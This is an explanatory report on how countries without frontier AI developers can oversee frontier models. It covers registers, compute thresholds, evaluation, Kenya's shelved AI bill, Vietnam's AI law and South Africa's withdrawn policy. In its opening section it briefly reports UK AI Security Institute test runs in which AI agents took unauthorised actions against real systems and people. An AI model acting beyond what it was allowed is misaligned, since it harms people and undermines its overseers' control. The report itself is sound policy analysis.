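# Frontier AI oversight in jurisdictions with little regulatory capacity

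## What frontier AI oversight asks of a regulator

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model with capabilities at or near the highest available at the time. Such a model can perform many different tasks, from writing software to summarising a court judgment, and other firms can build it into their own products. Most general-purpose models are far less capable than frontier models, and a model that led the field two years ago may now be ordinary.

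Very few organisations build frontier models, and nearly all of them are in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for instance) or China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the borderline cases, Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada. Both train general-purpose models, but outside estimates of the computation involved place both below the frontier. People in most countries therefore use models trained abroad, either through an app or through a local company's product that passes each request to the developer's servers. If the developer has released an open-weight model, they can also download its parameters and run it on their own machines.

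A model gets its capabilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them, along with their risks. In an example from Schwab and colleagues, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls. The images can then turn up in any country the model reaches. Much the same holds for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, pose a further risk. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed nineteen events in ten test runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people. A health ministry can study the chatbot in its own hospitals closely and learn almost nothing about these risks, because one application exposes only a small part of what the underlying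 model can do.

### Registration, compute thresholds and evaluation

Registration is a duty to enter a model or system, with specified facts about it, in a list that an authority keeps. The duty can fall on the provider, which develops the model or system or puts it on the market under its own name, or on the deployer, which puts the system to use, such as a bank or a ministry. A register costs little to set up, since it needs only a form, a database and somebody to receive the entries. Officials then have to find the firms that never registered, which the register can't help them do. They also have to check at least some entries against something other than the provider's word, and understand them well enough to notice that a "customer service tool" is being used to decide who gets a loan. Finally, they need to be able to order a correction or stop the use. Without officials to do this work,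 a register tells a government whom to call when something goes wrong, but does little else.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP. The attraction for a small regulator is that it can sort models by a number, without testing any of them. For a standard language model the number follows from a rule of thumb:

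training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU's threshold. With eight trillion tokens, it takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under. Developers know both the parameter and token counts but often publish neither. A regulator can easily receive the FLOP figure if the developer sends it, but checking it requires either access to training records or an engineer who can make a decent estimate from outside. Officials must also understand that the figure measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Crossing the threshold has no effect unless some other duty begins there and somebody enforces it.

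Evaluation means testing what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. A regulator can run the tests itself or require the provider to run them and report the results. Running them takes computing power, access to the model, sometimes to a version without its safeguards, and people who know, for example, what a serious cyberattack involves. Interpreting a provider's results is often no easier. A provider may truthfully report that its model failed at a dangerous task when the testers gave it too few attempts or poor tools, and only a reader who knows how such tests go wrong will check for this. The regulator also needs to know what counts as a bad result. The great majority of the safety-testing provisions that Schwab and colleagues examined name a test but don't specify the benchmark or the pass mark. Under such a provision, even an official with the power to restrict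 the model has no threshold to cite when a result is alarming.

### Capacity, and why it differs from jurisdiction

Regulatory capacity is the staff, expertise, money, legal powers and access to information that a regulator can actually use. An agency can have some of these without the others. It may have forty inspectors but nobody who has tested a language model, or the power to fine but no budget for lawyers to defend the fine on appeal. Information is sometimes available without any legal power to demand it, as when the UK institute tests models that companies choose to submit. An agency that lacks staff can pay an outside laboratory to run tests, and a good report from a foreign regulator can replace a test the agency could not have run itself. In either case, the agency still needs someone who can understand the report.

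Governments also have other uses for the same resources. Schwab and colleagues note that much national AI policy in countries without a frontier developer aims to get a fair share of the benefits, through access to computing, skills and tools in local languages. For many governments, this is more pressing than oversight. A state with a handful of AI specialists has to decide how many it can spare for oversight.

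A regulator also needs jurisdiction, meaning legal authority over a particular company. A regulator with broad powers at home may have none it can use against a developer with no office, staff or assets in the country. An agency with fifty good engineers but no authority over a foreign provider could test whatever the public can access, but couldn't make the company hand over its internal results. If another agency had full authority but only two generalist officials, it could demand those results but wouldn't know how to interpret them. Training and salaries would help the second agency but not the first, which would need a law that covers the company, some control over its access to the market, or a foreign authority willing to act.

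Schwab and colleagues see jurisdiction as the problem shared by the countries they studied, each of which has to govern models built elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax". They also write that the gap in evaluation outside the EU is one of authority rather than capability. That is plausible for the United Kingdom or Japan, whose institutes can test models but cannot compel anything. It is much less secure as a general claim, because a country can easily lack both. None of the eleven jurisdictions in their sample with an evaluation body is in Africa or Latin America, and the study did not measure capability.

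The gap in jurisdiction is narrower for deployers. A central bank has no authority over a model developer in California, but it licenses and regularly inspects the local bank that uses the developer's model. In the sample, 55 provisions are formally guidance but come from a body with enforcement powers. Fifteen of these are in four documents from authorities that supervise financial firms in Israel, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. A bank that ignores such guidance can expect questions at the next inspection. According to Schwab and colleagues, Anton Leicht concludes that countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on deployment. Most of the provisions in the sample already focus on deployment.

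A regulator that uses an existing reporting duty to oversee AI is limited to the events that duty already covers. If banks must report fraud, data breaches and outages, a model failure that causes none of these may go unreported, however serious it is. Supervising the bank also does not show the regulator what the model could do if others used it.

### Two attempts at measurement

Schwab and colleagues, most of them at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, released their working paper in August 2026. They chose twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how others use or regulate the models. These include Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa, as well as Japan, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the EU as a whole. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the team searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on general-purpose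 AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibiting uses or capabilities and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They worked from original texts. A language model proposed most of the entries, and a researcher checked each entry against its source. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a result.

The 101 documents reviewed contain 382 provisions. Only 85 of these, or 22 percent, are in binding law, and the EU (26) and Brazil (18) account for more than half of those. About half the jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. Kenya has provisions in all four areas but none in binding law. Its provisions come from a strategy, a code of practice and a bill that parliament had not passed.

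AI oversight also relies mostly on existing institutions. Of the 144 public bodies that the documents name, 113 existed before they took on AI. Of these, 84 have since received a formal AI mandate, and the other 29 deal with AI under their old functions. The remaining 31 bodies were created for AI. An existing regulator has trained inspectors, files on the firms it supervises and authority that those firms are used to obeying, but it probably has nobody who can read a model evaluation. The study doesn't show which of these matters more, because it records the powers a body holds on paper and leaves out its staff, budget and technical skill.

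The 22 percent figure has other limitations. The team chose the sample by judgement and warns against generalising from it, and a group that includes the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan will look better equipped than most of the world. The team left out defence and national security, and based its categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU fills them best. Legal form is also an uneven guide to behaviour. A Japanese expert told the team that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan, which has no binding provisions, may get more compliance than the coding suggests. The figure is therefore good evidence of how little of this governance a court could enforce, but weak evidence of how much of it works.

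The other measurement comes closer to measuring capacity, though its reliability is less certain. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assesses the "readiness" of 24 countries, including China. The Conference's AI committee convened the work. Two of the three co-leads are at Chinese institutions, Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the third, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at Cambridge. The writing group came from the Conference and Chinese research institutions, and the many contributors include Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. Readers should know about these ties, but they don't show that the grades are wrong, and the method is unusually explicit.

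The researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether a national AI safety institute exists or whether a regulator has penalised a specific AI product. They combined the answers into 22 indicators, graded each from S (highest) to D, and treated the two highest grades as "relatively stable arrangements". About two-thirds of the countries reach that level for setting standards. Fewer than 40 percent reach it for adversarial testing and safety audits, around a quarter for incident reporting, and roughly a fifth for controls on deployment.

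The thirteen high-income countries are clearly ahead, with stronger rules, research, evaluation and specialist bodies. The eight upper-middle-income countries have made progress on institutions and on monitoring risks, but are weaker on assigning responsibility and on international coordination. The lower-middle-income and low-income countries, grouped together, are at a similar overall level to the upper-middle-income group. They fall furthest short in technical safety and evaluation, and in assigning responsibility.

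That similarity would be encouraging if the last group were larger, but it contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, and India's size and software industry make it a poor stand-in for countries with a small civil service. The World Internet Conference declines to extend the findings to countries outside the sample. The findings also rely on public information, so a "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. A government that does the work but publishes little will score below one that publishes a great deal, and poorer administrations may well publish less.

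The grades also measure more than a country's regulator. Safety tests published by its companies and universities count towards its result, which favours the United States and China, both in the sample. The questions on money and staff, among the 130, cover only whether a dedicated budget or a training programme for civil servants exists, not amounts or headcounts. A country can earn the second-highest grade on the indicator for organisation and resources without a published budget if it has a permanent body, binding rules for the government's own use of AI and, for example, a training programme. The two studies together include five African countries.

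### South Africa's withdrawn policy

Neither study could observe whether officials do the checking that oversight depends on. South Africa offers a small, public example. On 10 April 2026, its Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft national AI policy for comment, with cabinet approval. News24 then discovered that several of the academic journals cited in the draft were "completely fictitious", ITWeb reported. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) put the share of invented academic references at 10 percent or more. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April.

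The reason is not in dispute. The government's own account, SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), reports that Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper verification. He promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. Later in the year he said more bluntly, "We didn't interrogate the bibliography", which Whitehead (2026) used as a headline.

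Malatsi's April statement mentions neither staff numbers nor budget, so the episode doesn't prove that the department was short of people or money. It does show weak drafting capacity in a narrower sense, because a national policy went through the department and cabinet without anyone looking up the references. Looking up a journal takes minutes and requires no technical knowledge. Checking a provider's account of its own safety tests is the same kind of task but far harder. News24 was also able to check the references because the draft was public, whereas outsiders couldn't check a provider's confidential filing.

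The mistake has also delayed the policy. When the draft came out, the law firm Fasken, in *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment* (2026), expected a final policy by the end of the 2026/27 financial year, in March 2027, and supporting regulation from 2027/28. According to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, a redraft should now reach cabinet by March 2027, and the public will comment only after that. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reported that in November the officials rewriting the policy told members of parliament they had no mandate to brief them, while the committee was weighing a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. The withdrawn draft had been the only South African document that Schwab and colleagues considered a candidate for their study.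 Without it, South Africa is the only one of the twenty jurisdictions with no provision in any of the four areas.

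## Registering AI systems under Kenya's shelved bill and Vietnam's law

Kenya got further than South Africa. Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 would have created a national AI regulator and a public register of high-risk systems. The bill was published on 19 February and had its first reading in the Senate on 2 April, but by October a Senate committee had rejected it. Vietnam's National Assembly passed a law in December 2025 that is now in force. Like Kenya's bill, it relies on companies declaring their systems to the authorities. Both countries import most of the advanced models they use, so an entry in either register would usually describe a local product with a foreign model inside it.

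### The regulator Kenya proposed

The law firm Oraro reproduced the bill clause by clause with comments, and *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (Parliament of Kenya, 2026) is the Senate's own digest of it. Their accounts of the main provisions match.

The bill would set up an independent Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. Clause 10 gives the office a long list of functions. It would assess the risks of AI systems, audit them for compliance, monitor those already on the market and investigate complaints. It would also write standards, run supervised trials of new products, study job losses and environmental effects, teach the public about AI and keep the register. Under clause 11, its officers could enter premises on reasonable notice, inspect systems and data, demand documents, summon witnesses and issue enforcement notices. They could also impose administrative fines,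 at levels that later regulations would set.

Those powers would be enough to inspect a bank in Mombasa properly, but the office might not have the staff to do it. Under clause 21, its money would come from the National Assembly, from grants, gifts and donations, and from funds it receives through its work. The bill sets no minimum budget or number of staff, and clause 21 doesn't exclude donations from companies that the office regulates. Latif (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a legal analysis from the University of Nairobi, calls the funding "entirely inadequate" for the office's mandate and notes that the central bank, which does comparable technical supervision in one sector, has an annual budget in the billions of shillings. The comparison is rough because a central bank does much more than supervise, but the concern is fair. Latif proposes a guaranteed minimum budget,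 set as a percentage of the information and communications sector's revenue.

Clause 14 would also let the Commissioner delegate work to any regulator established by an Act of Parliament, including the central bank and the Communications Authority. Latif objects that the bill has no procedure for dividing responsibilities or settling disputes between regulators. The advisory committee also has no seat for a financial regulator, although Latif says finance uses AI more than any other part of the Kenyan economy.

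### Risk classes, duties and penalties

Clause 25 sets out four risk classes. The Commissioner would classify systems, and the Cabinet Secretary (minister) for information and communications would put the categories into regulations on the Commissioner's recommendation.

- Unacceptable risk covers systems that "pose severe threats", and the bill bans them.
- High risk covers systems in critical sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration.
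- Limited risk covers systems with moderate risks.
- Minimal risk covers systems with negligible risks.

The seven sectors cover much of the economy. A crop-disease app, a tutoring program and a tool that sorts job applications could all be high-risk, but clause 2 leaves the definition to regulations. As Latif notes, a Kenyan refused a loan by a credit-scoring system couldn't be sure of the high-risk protections until those regulations existed.

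Most of the duties are in clause 26, which applies to providers and deployers of high-risk systems. Before deployment, they must assess the system's risks and its effect on human rights. They must make its decisions traceable and explainable, and protect it against attack. They must also keep records of its training datasets, inputs, outputs and performance for at least five years. The Commissioner would review the assessments for public-sector systems, while private companies would keep theirs and provide them only on request. Clause 28 also requires the provider of each high-risk system to submit an annual compliance report, and the non-confidential parts would be open to the public.

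Clause 35 makes many breaches criminal. Running a banned system, or deploying a high-risk one without the risk assessment, carries a fine of up to five million shillings, up to two years in prison, or both. Failing to disclose required information, giving the office false information or not submitting a required report carries a fine of up to one million shillings, up to six months in prison, or both. Directors who knew of an offence and didn't exercise due diligence are also guilty. The offences don't include failing to keep the five-year records, so a company that did so would probably face an administrative fine at most.

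The subsections of the bill that set the penalties refer to offences "under section 34", but the offences are in section 35. Section 34 covers public bodies' compliance with the Act, so the penalties, read literally, apply to no offence. Parliament's lawyers would presumably have caught this before a final vote, though the Senate's digest repeats the error.

Some accounts of the bill describe provisions that neither Oraro's text nor the digest contains. *Senate Introduces an AI Bill That Proposes an AI Commissioner* (Ngugi, 2026) lists a separate AI Authority that would set standards. The later *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) repeats this and adds fines based on a percentage of annual turnover. Schwab and colleagues mention accredited auditors. The bill provides for one office with an advisory committee, fixed maximum fines for offences,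 and audits by the office. Because it leaves the details of audits and administrative fines to the minister, regulations might later have added outside auditors or turnover-based administrative fines, but a new authority would have needed an amendment.

### What the register would miss

Clause 27, a single sentence, requires the Commissioner to maintain a public register of high-risk AI systems, including those that county governments use. No clause obliges a company to file an entry or specifies what an entry should contain. Ngugi's April article describes registration as mandatory for high-risk systems, with fees. Regulations under clause 36, which covers "fees, forms, and administrative procedures", could have made it mandatory. Without them, the office would have to build the register from complaints, its own searches and the annual reports, the first of which might arrive many months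 after a system went into use.

Even a complete register would list systems by what people use them for, although a frontier model has the same dangerous capabilities in every use. If a hospital in Kisumu used a model to decide which patients to see first, the system would get an entry because it is used in healthcare. If an advertising agency used the same model to write slogans, that would probably count as minimal risk and get no entry. The developer's own app would also get no entry, even if a student used it for help breaking into a computer network, unless the office decided that the app belonged to one of the critical sectors.

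The bill also doesn't require entries to name the underlying model. If forty Kenyan companies built high-risk products on the same model, the register would have forty entries under forty product names. If the model's developer announced that a safeguard had failed, the Commissioner couldn't use the register to find out which hospitals and lenders were affected.

The bill has no tier for general-purpose models, let alone frontier models. It defines generative AI, but uses the term only to define synthetic media such as deepfakes. The minister might have been able to add a tier, because clause 25 introduces its four classes with "including". Any new class would have applied to systems, though, not models. The Commissioner could also have put a dangerous chatbot in the unacceptable class, but the only consequence would have been a ban, which is a drastic step for an office that has no means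 of testing the model.

Latif considers the bill's largest structural gap to be its lack of any provision on foundation models, which are models that others build products on. In Latif's reading, the definitions of provider and deployer assume some presence in Kenya, so the foreign developer has no obligations. That may go slightly too far, because the definition of a provider covers anyone who develops a system and places it on the market under their own name, and does not expressly require them to be in Kenya. A court could apply it to a foreign company offering its own chatbot to Kenyans. The definition fits much less well when the company only supplies a model to a Kenyan business, since the product then carries the Kenyan business's name. The powers in clause 11 are also of little use against a company with no premises to enter or staff to summon in Kenya.

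### One entry, step by step

A hypothetical Nairobi company with eight employees sells loan-scoring software to small lenders. It downloads an open-weight model from a foreign developer and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 30,000 old loan files. A lender in Nakuru buys the software.

Finance is one of the critical sectors, so this example assumes that the regulations class the software as high-risk. The company is the provider because it sells the product under its own name, and the lender is the deployer. Clause 26 places the same duties on "a provider or deployer", so each could reasonably believe that the other is doing the risk assessment. If the company does it, the company keeps the document and the software goes live. Some months later, the company sends the Commissioner its first annual report, which an official uses to create an entry.

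| Fact about the system | What the company knows | What the office could check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and customers | All of it | Visit the lender; compare the customer list with the central bank's list of licensed lenders |
| Underlying model and version | Which file it downloaded | Compare that file with the developer's published copy |
| Data for fine-tuning | All 30,000 loan files | Inspect a sample at the company's premises |
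| Data for the original training | Whatever the developer has published | Read the same publication |
| The developer's safety tests | Whatever the developer has published | Read the same publication |
| Treatment of loan applicants | Its own test results and the lender's records | Submit test applications; read a sample of refusals |

The company would have trouble keeping the five-year record of "training datasets". It can keep the 30,000 loan files, but it never had the data behind the original model. Ngugi pointed out in April that many Kenyan developers adapt open-source models from elsewhere, and that a full account of how those models were trained "is not theirs to provide". The clause may cover only the training that the company did itself, but the wording leaves this unclear. An honest company would write "unknown" in its report, but one worried about the law's many prison terms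 might copy two paragraphs from the original developer's website, and the official would have no way to tell whether they were true.

A company that sends each request to the developer's servers knows even less. The developer may update the model without much notice, so the company might not know exactly which version scored a loan application in March. The company also has no model file for an official to inspect.

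Still, the office could learn a good deal about the lending. Latif gives the example of a system that marks people down because of their postal address, which in Nairobi correlates with race and income. An official could test for this by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the address, one in wealthy Westlands and the other in Kibera, a poor settlement. If the scores differ substantially across a few hundred pairs, the Commissioner has grounds for an enforcement notice. The test is tedious, but an official can run it with a spreadsheet and without the cooperation of the model's developer. It doesn't cover the model's risks outside lending.

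### The rejection, and the argument about copying Europe

Ngugi reported the committee's decision on 16 October 2026. The Standing Committee on Information, Communication and Technology thought the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry, and feared that they would drive local developers out of the market. On 4 December, Whitehead's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (2026) reported that the committee had advised the Senate not to proceed with the bill and to wait for a national policy before legislating on AI. This is only a recommendation, as the committee can't defeat a bill alone. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), an entry in a parliamentary tracker, listed the bill in August as at second reading, with no recorded vote.

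The committee had a point about costs. The eight-person company in Nairobi would have had to write assessments, keep records, file reports and worry about prison, while the developer of its model would have had little or nothing to do. Gichana (2026) had made a similar case in March in *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, adding that existing regulators could do many of the Commissioner's jobs and that the central bank already has rules on technological change in banking. That argument is reasonable for lenders. Gichana's use of the United States as a model is less persuasive, because the American government has jurisdiction over OpenAI and Anthropic and can act later if a light approach fails, an option Kenya can't assume it will have.

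Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, two scholars of technology law, agree in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) that Africa needs AI legislation, but they object to passing more of it while earlier technology laws go unenforced, and to modelling it on the EU's. Many African countries have data protection laws but never set up a body to oversee them, or underfunded the one they set up. The Kenyan and Ethiopian AI bills adopt the EU's practice of sorting systems by risk. Yilma and Mutung'u doubt that a law designed for "mature digital markets, well-resourced regulators" and consumers who know their rights will work where institutions are weak and few people can exercise those rights. They want governments to start by finding out how companies and public services use AI, who controls the data, and who is harmed when a system gets something wrong.

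The evidence from data protection only partly fits Kenya, because Kenya has a working data protection office, whatever its resources. The evidence does support the narrower claim that passing a law doesn't produce the staff to carry it out. Kenya's bill is a good example, with a dozen or more functions and an uncertain budget.

The bill copies the EU's risk classes, which need many inspectors because they cover so many products. It omits the EU's separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which fall on few companies and would have been far more relevant to frontier AI. Nyamu could not have expected the same results from copying those duties, however. As Latif points out, foreign providers comply with EU rules because the EU market is too large to abandon, and Kenya has no such leverage on its own. Latif proposes instead that Kenya claim authority over a foreign system's effects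 inside the country, as it did in 2020 when it taxed foreign digital services on their revenue from Kenyan users. Foreign providers of systems in high-risk uses would then register with the Commissioner, supply technical documents and submit to assessment. The legal basis seems sound enough, but the tax is a weaker precedent in practice, because an official can estimate a company's Kenyan revenue from payments, while nobody can work out a model's training data that way.

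Those who regret the rejection can point to people whom existing law protects badly. Ngugi wrote in April that algorithms were already rejecting loans and screening job candidates in Kenya. Ngugi overstated the problem by adding that there were "no rules governing them", since the Data Protection Act of 2019 offers some protection against automated decisions, as Ngugi's October article acknowledges. But Latif finds that the Act's consent rules suit machine learning poorly, and that the central bank's 2022 regulations on digital lenders don't cover how a lender's software makes decisions. According to iAfrica, the High Court issued an order on 6 February in response to an urgent petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality.

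Waiting for a policy might settle which regulator does what. The ministry took comments on a draft until 4 August, according to allAfrica's *Govt Opens Public Participation On Kenya's AI Policy* (2026). But Kenya already has an AI strategy, and South Africa's experience shows how long a policy can take. The committee could instead have recommended a shorter bill, without prison terms and with duties limited to a few uses. The delay is a real loss for loans, hiring and medical decisions, but much less of one for frontier models, which the bill barely addressed. On frontier models, Kenya mainly loses an office that could hire specialists and work with foreign regulators, as clause 11 would have allowed.

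### Vietnam's law

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. According to the Vietnamese government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Article 9 sets three levels of risk for AI systems, and companies do most of the classifying. High-risk systems can cause significant harm to life, health, rights, public interests or national security. Medium-risk systems can confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or its output. This category probably includes most general chatbots. All other systems are low-risk.

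Vietnam's law specifies who must file, which Kenya's bill didn't. Under Article 10, the provider classifies its own system before putting it into use. If the system is medium- or high-risk, the provider must also prepare a dossier and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through a national online portal. The deployer inherits the provider's classification, but must work with the provider to reclassify the system if the deployer makes changes that create new or higher risks.

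Decree 142, in force since 1 May, sets out the procedure. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) explains that notification is a self-declaration, after which the portal automatically issues an identification code and a confirmation. Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* also notes that no official has to approve anything first. The ministry therefore avoids a backlog of applications, but a code shows only that someone submitted a form. After notification, high-risk systems face periodic inspections, and medium-risk systems face reports, random sampling or assessments by independent organisations. If inspectors find a false or mistaken declaration, the authority can demand a new classification or more documents, or suspend the system.

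The decree also deals sensibly with the Nairobi company's problem, because a provider has to supply only information that it controls and can lawfully obtain. It generally needn't disclose source code, model parameters or raw training data. A small company in Hanoi that adapts a foreign model can therefore file a truthful dossier, but the ministry learns very little about the model. Article 14 of the law has a similar limit, so even the provider of a high-risk system doesn't have to hand over its detailed algorithms or parameters.

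Vietnam's scheme also largely omits frontier models. According to index.vn's *classification of ai system risk levels into high medium and low*, the decree's risk classification applies to AI systems, and to models only when they are components of a particular system. The law mentions general-purpose models in its provisions on infrastructure and technology, as something for Vietnam to develop. It goes further than Kenya's bill in defining a developer separately, as whoever builds or trains a model or system and controls the technical methods, training data or parameters. When a serious incident occurs in an AI system, Article 12 requires both its developers and its providers to fix, suspend or recall the system and to notify the authorities. This gives Vietnam a legal claim on the company that trained the model, but only after a serious incident.

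#### Foreign providers and foreign assessments

The law applies to foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must have a legal point of contact in the country. If the system is on the list for mandatory certification, the provider needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Tilleke & Gibbins report that the decree doesn't clarify how this applies to services offered from abroad. Because the requirement for a local contact is in the article on high-risk systems, the foreign provider of a chatbot in the medium class would have to notify the ministry but apparently wouldn't need a contact in Vietnam.

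Before going into service, high-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, which verifies that they meet the law's requirements. A "registered or recognized" assessment organisation must evaluate systems on the mandatory list. Providers of other high-risk systems may do the assessment themselves or hire such an organisation.

Vietnam's rules only partly settle whether a foreign assessment counts. Tilleke & Gibbins report that the decree accepts equivalent international technical documentation, so a provider can reuse documents it prepared for another country in its dossier. The word "recognized" leaves room for Vietnam to approve foreign assessment organisations, but neither Article 13 nor Tilleke & Gibbins' account of the decree establishes that a foreign certificate is enough. Further guidance on how to assess conformity was still pending in June.

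#### The list and the portal

The Prime Minister has since issued the list of high-risk systems, which took effect on 15 August. The law firm Morrison Foerster counts 46 systems: 31 in transport, seven concerning ethnicity and religion, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in litigation. A provider can check whether its product is listed, which is a great improvement on Kenya's open-ended sectors. But the list is uneven, with two-thirds of it in transport and no category for hiring or general-purpose AI. It is also unlikely to include systems that could do serious damage in ways officials did not foresee.

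Vietnam's law sets out a clear design for a register, but as of June 2026 the country had no experience of running one. On 5 June, three months after the law took effect, Tilleke & Gibbins wrote that the portal had not opened, so no company had registered through it, and that the ministry had announced no other formal way to submit a notification. A slow start would be normal under the transition rules, which give existing high-risk systems until 1 March 2027, or September 2027 in education, healthcare and banking.

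### A register that a small office could use

Before writing its regulations, a small office should work out how many entries it can read. To use invented numbers, if Kenya's seven sectors had produced 2,000 annual reports and each took an official two days to read and check, the work would take 4,000 working days, or about eighteen people working full-time for a year. One person could handle 100 reports. Vietnam keeps its high-risk group small by naming particular systems. Its decree also lets certain internal and office-support tools fall outside the medium- and high-risk classes, which should remove many entries that nobody would read. The medium-risk class could still be very large, and random sampling is probably the only way to cope with it.

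Each entry should require facts that the company knows and an official can verify. These include the provider's legal name, a contact who can be reached by phone, the deployers, the purpose, the underlying model and its version, and the results of any tests the company ran itself. Companies must be able to answer "unknown" to questions about the original training, or the register will fill up with guesses. The version of the underlying model is the most useful of these facts for frontier oversight, but clause 27 of Kenya's bill doesn't include it, and Tilleke & Gibbins don't mention it among the contents of Vietnam's dossier.

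The office also has to decide how to use the entries, and one good use is tracing affected products. If a developer announces that a certain version of its model can leak customers' data, an official can search for that version, find eleven products, call the eleven companies and send the names of the affected lenders to the central bank. This takes an afternoon and doesn't require anyone to understand how the model works. The entries could also help officials connect incidents. Vietnam requires companies to report urgent incidents within 72 hours and other serious ones within five working days, through the same portal that issues the identification codes. If the reports include those codes and the ministry has asked for the model's name, it could notice that five incidents in different industries involve the same model.

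Frontier models need a separate, much shorter list. So few companies make them that an office could write the entries itself from public information. Each entry would give the developer, the current versions, an address for urgent messages, and links to the developer's published safety tests. Neighbouring countries could share one list, much as governments already pool information on genetically modified organisms. Keeping it up to date might take one official a day or two each month. If Kenya could get foreign developers to comply, a legal duty to register, as Latif proposes, would add information they have not published.

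## Compute thresholds in South Korea and the EU, applied where no frontier models are trained

Regulators need a rule for deciding which models belong on a short list of frontier models. If an official just named the famous ones, a company on the list would soon ask why a rival's model was missing. The EU, South Korea and California all base their rule on training compute.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for using compute thresholds. It begins with scaling laws, the measured relationship between the compute used in training and a model's loss (its error in predicting data it hasn't seen). More compute lowers the loss, and models with a lower loss tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if somebody misuses it, or if it fails when many people rely on it. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it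 before there is a model to test. Since compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small companies. Cloud companies can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. A developer could use less compute to stay under the threshold, but would usually end up with a weaker model.

### Two numbers in three laws

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher. According to Schwab and colleagues, it defines a frontier model as a foundation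 model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

South Korea also uses 10²⁶, but with further conditions. Its Framework Act on AI, often called the AI Basic Act, leaves the details to an Enforcement Decree, which the president signed on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. Both took effect the next day. An industry filing on the rules for implementing the safety duties, BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), sets out the conditions. BSA represents software companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The duties apply only to AI that meets all three conditions:

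- its cumulative training compute is at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- its developers built it, and its operators run it, with the most advanced technology;
- it could seriously affect people's lives, bodily safety and basic rights on a wide scale.

The company responsible must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

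The compute threshold was attractive because officials could sort models without evaluating them, but applying the third condition requires roughly the information an evaluation is meant to provide. South Korea has specialists who can judge whether a model meets that condition. A country that copied the clause without such specialists would give every large developer an argument that the rules don't cover its models. Later in its filing, BSA treats any AI above 10²⁶ as covered, so companies may expect the threshold to decide most cases anyway.

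The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that the Korean figure follows a US national security memorandum, and that no model, Korean or foreign, yet met the standard, though the government expected some to do so soon. The ministry is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The notice containing the detailed duties was still a draft in August 2026. BSA wanted the ministry to delay it because a working group on reforming the Act was expected to consider whether cumulative compute was still the right criterion.

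Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU and South Korea use a threshold or a designation to determine which models their rules cover. Other countries that want such a rule have few examples to copy, and the EU and South Korea both have far more leverage over developers than most jurisdictions do.

### Working out the number

In symbols, the rule of thumb for training compute, C, with N parameters and D training tokens, is:

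C ≈ 6ND

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

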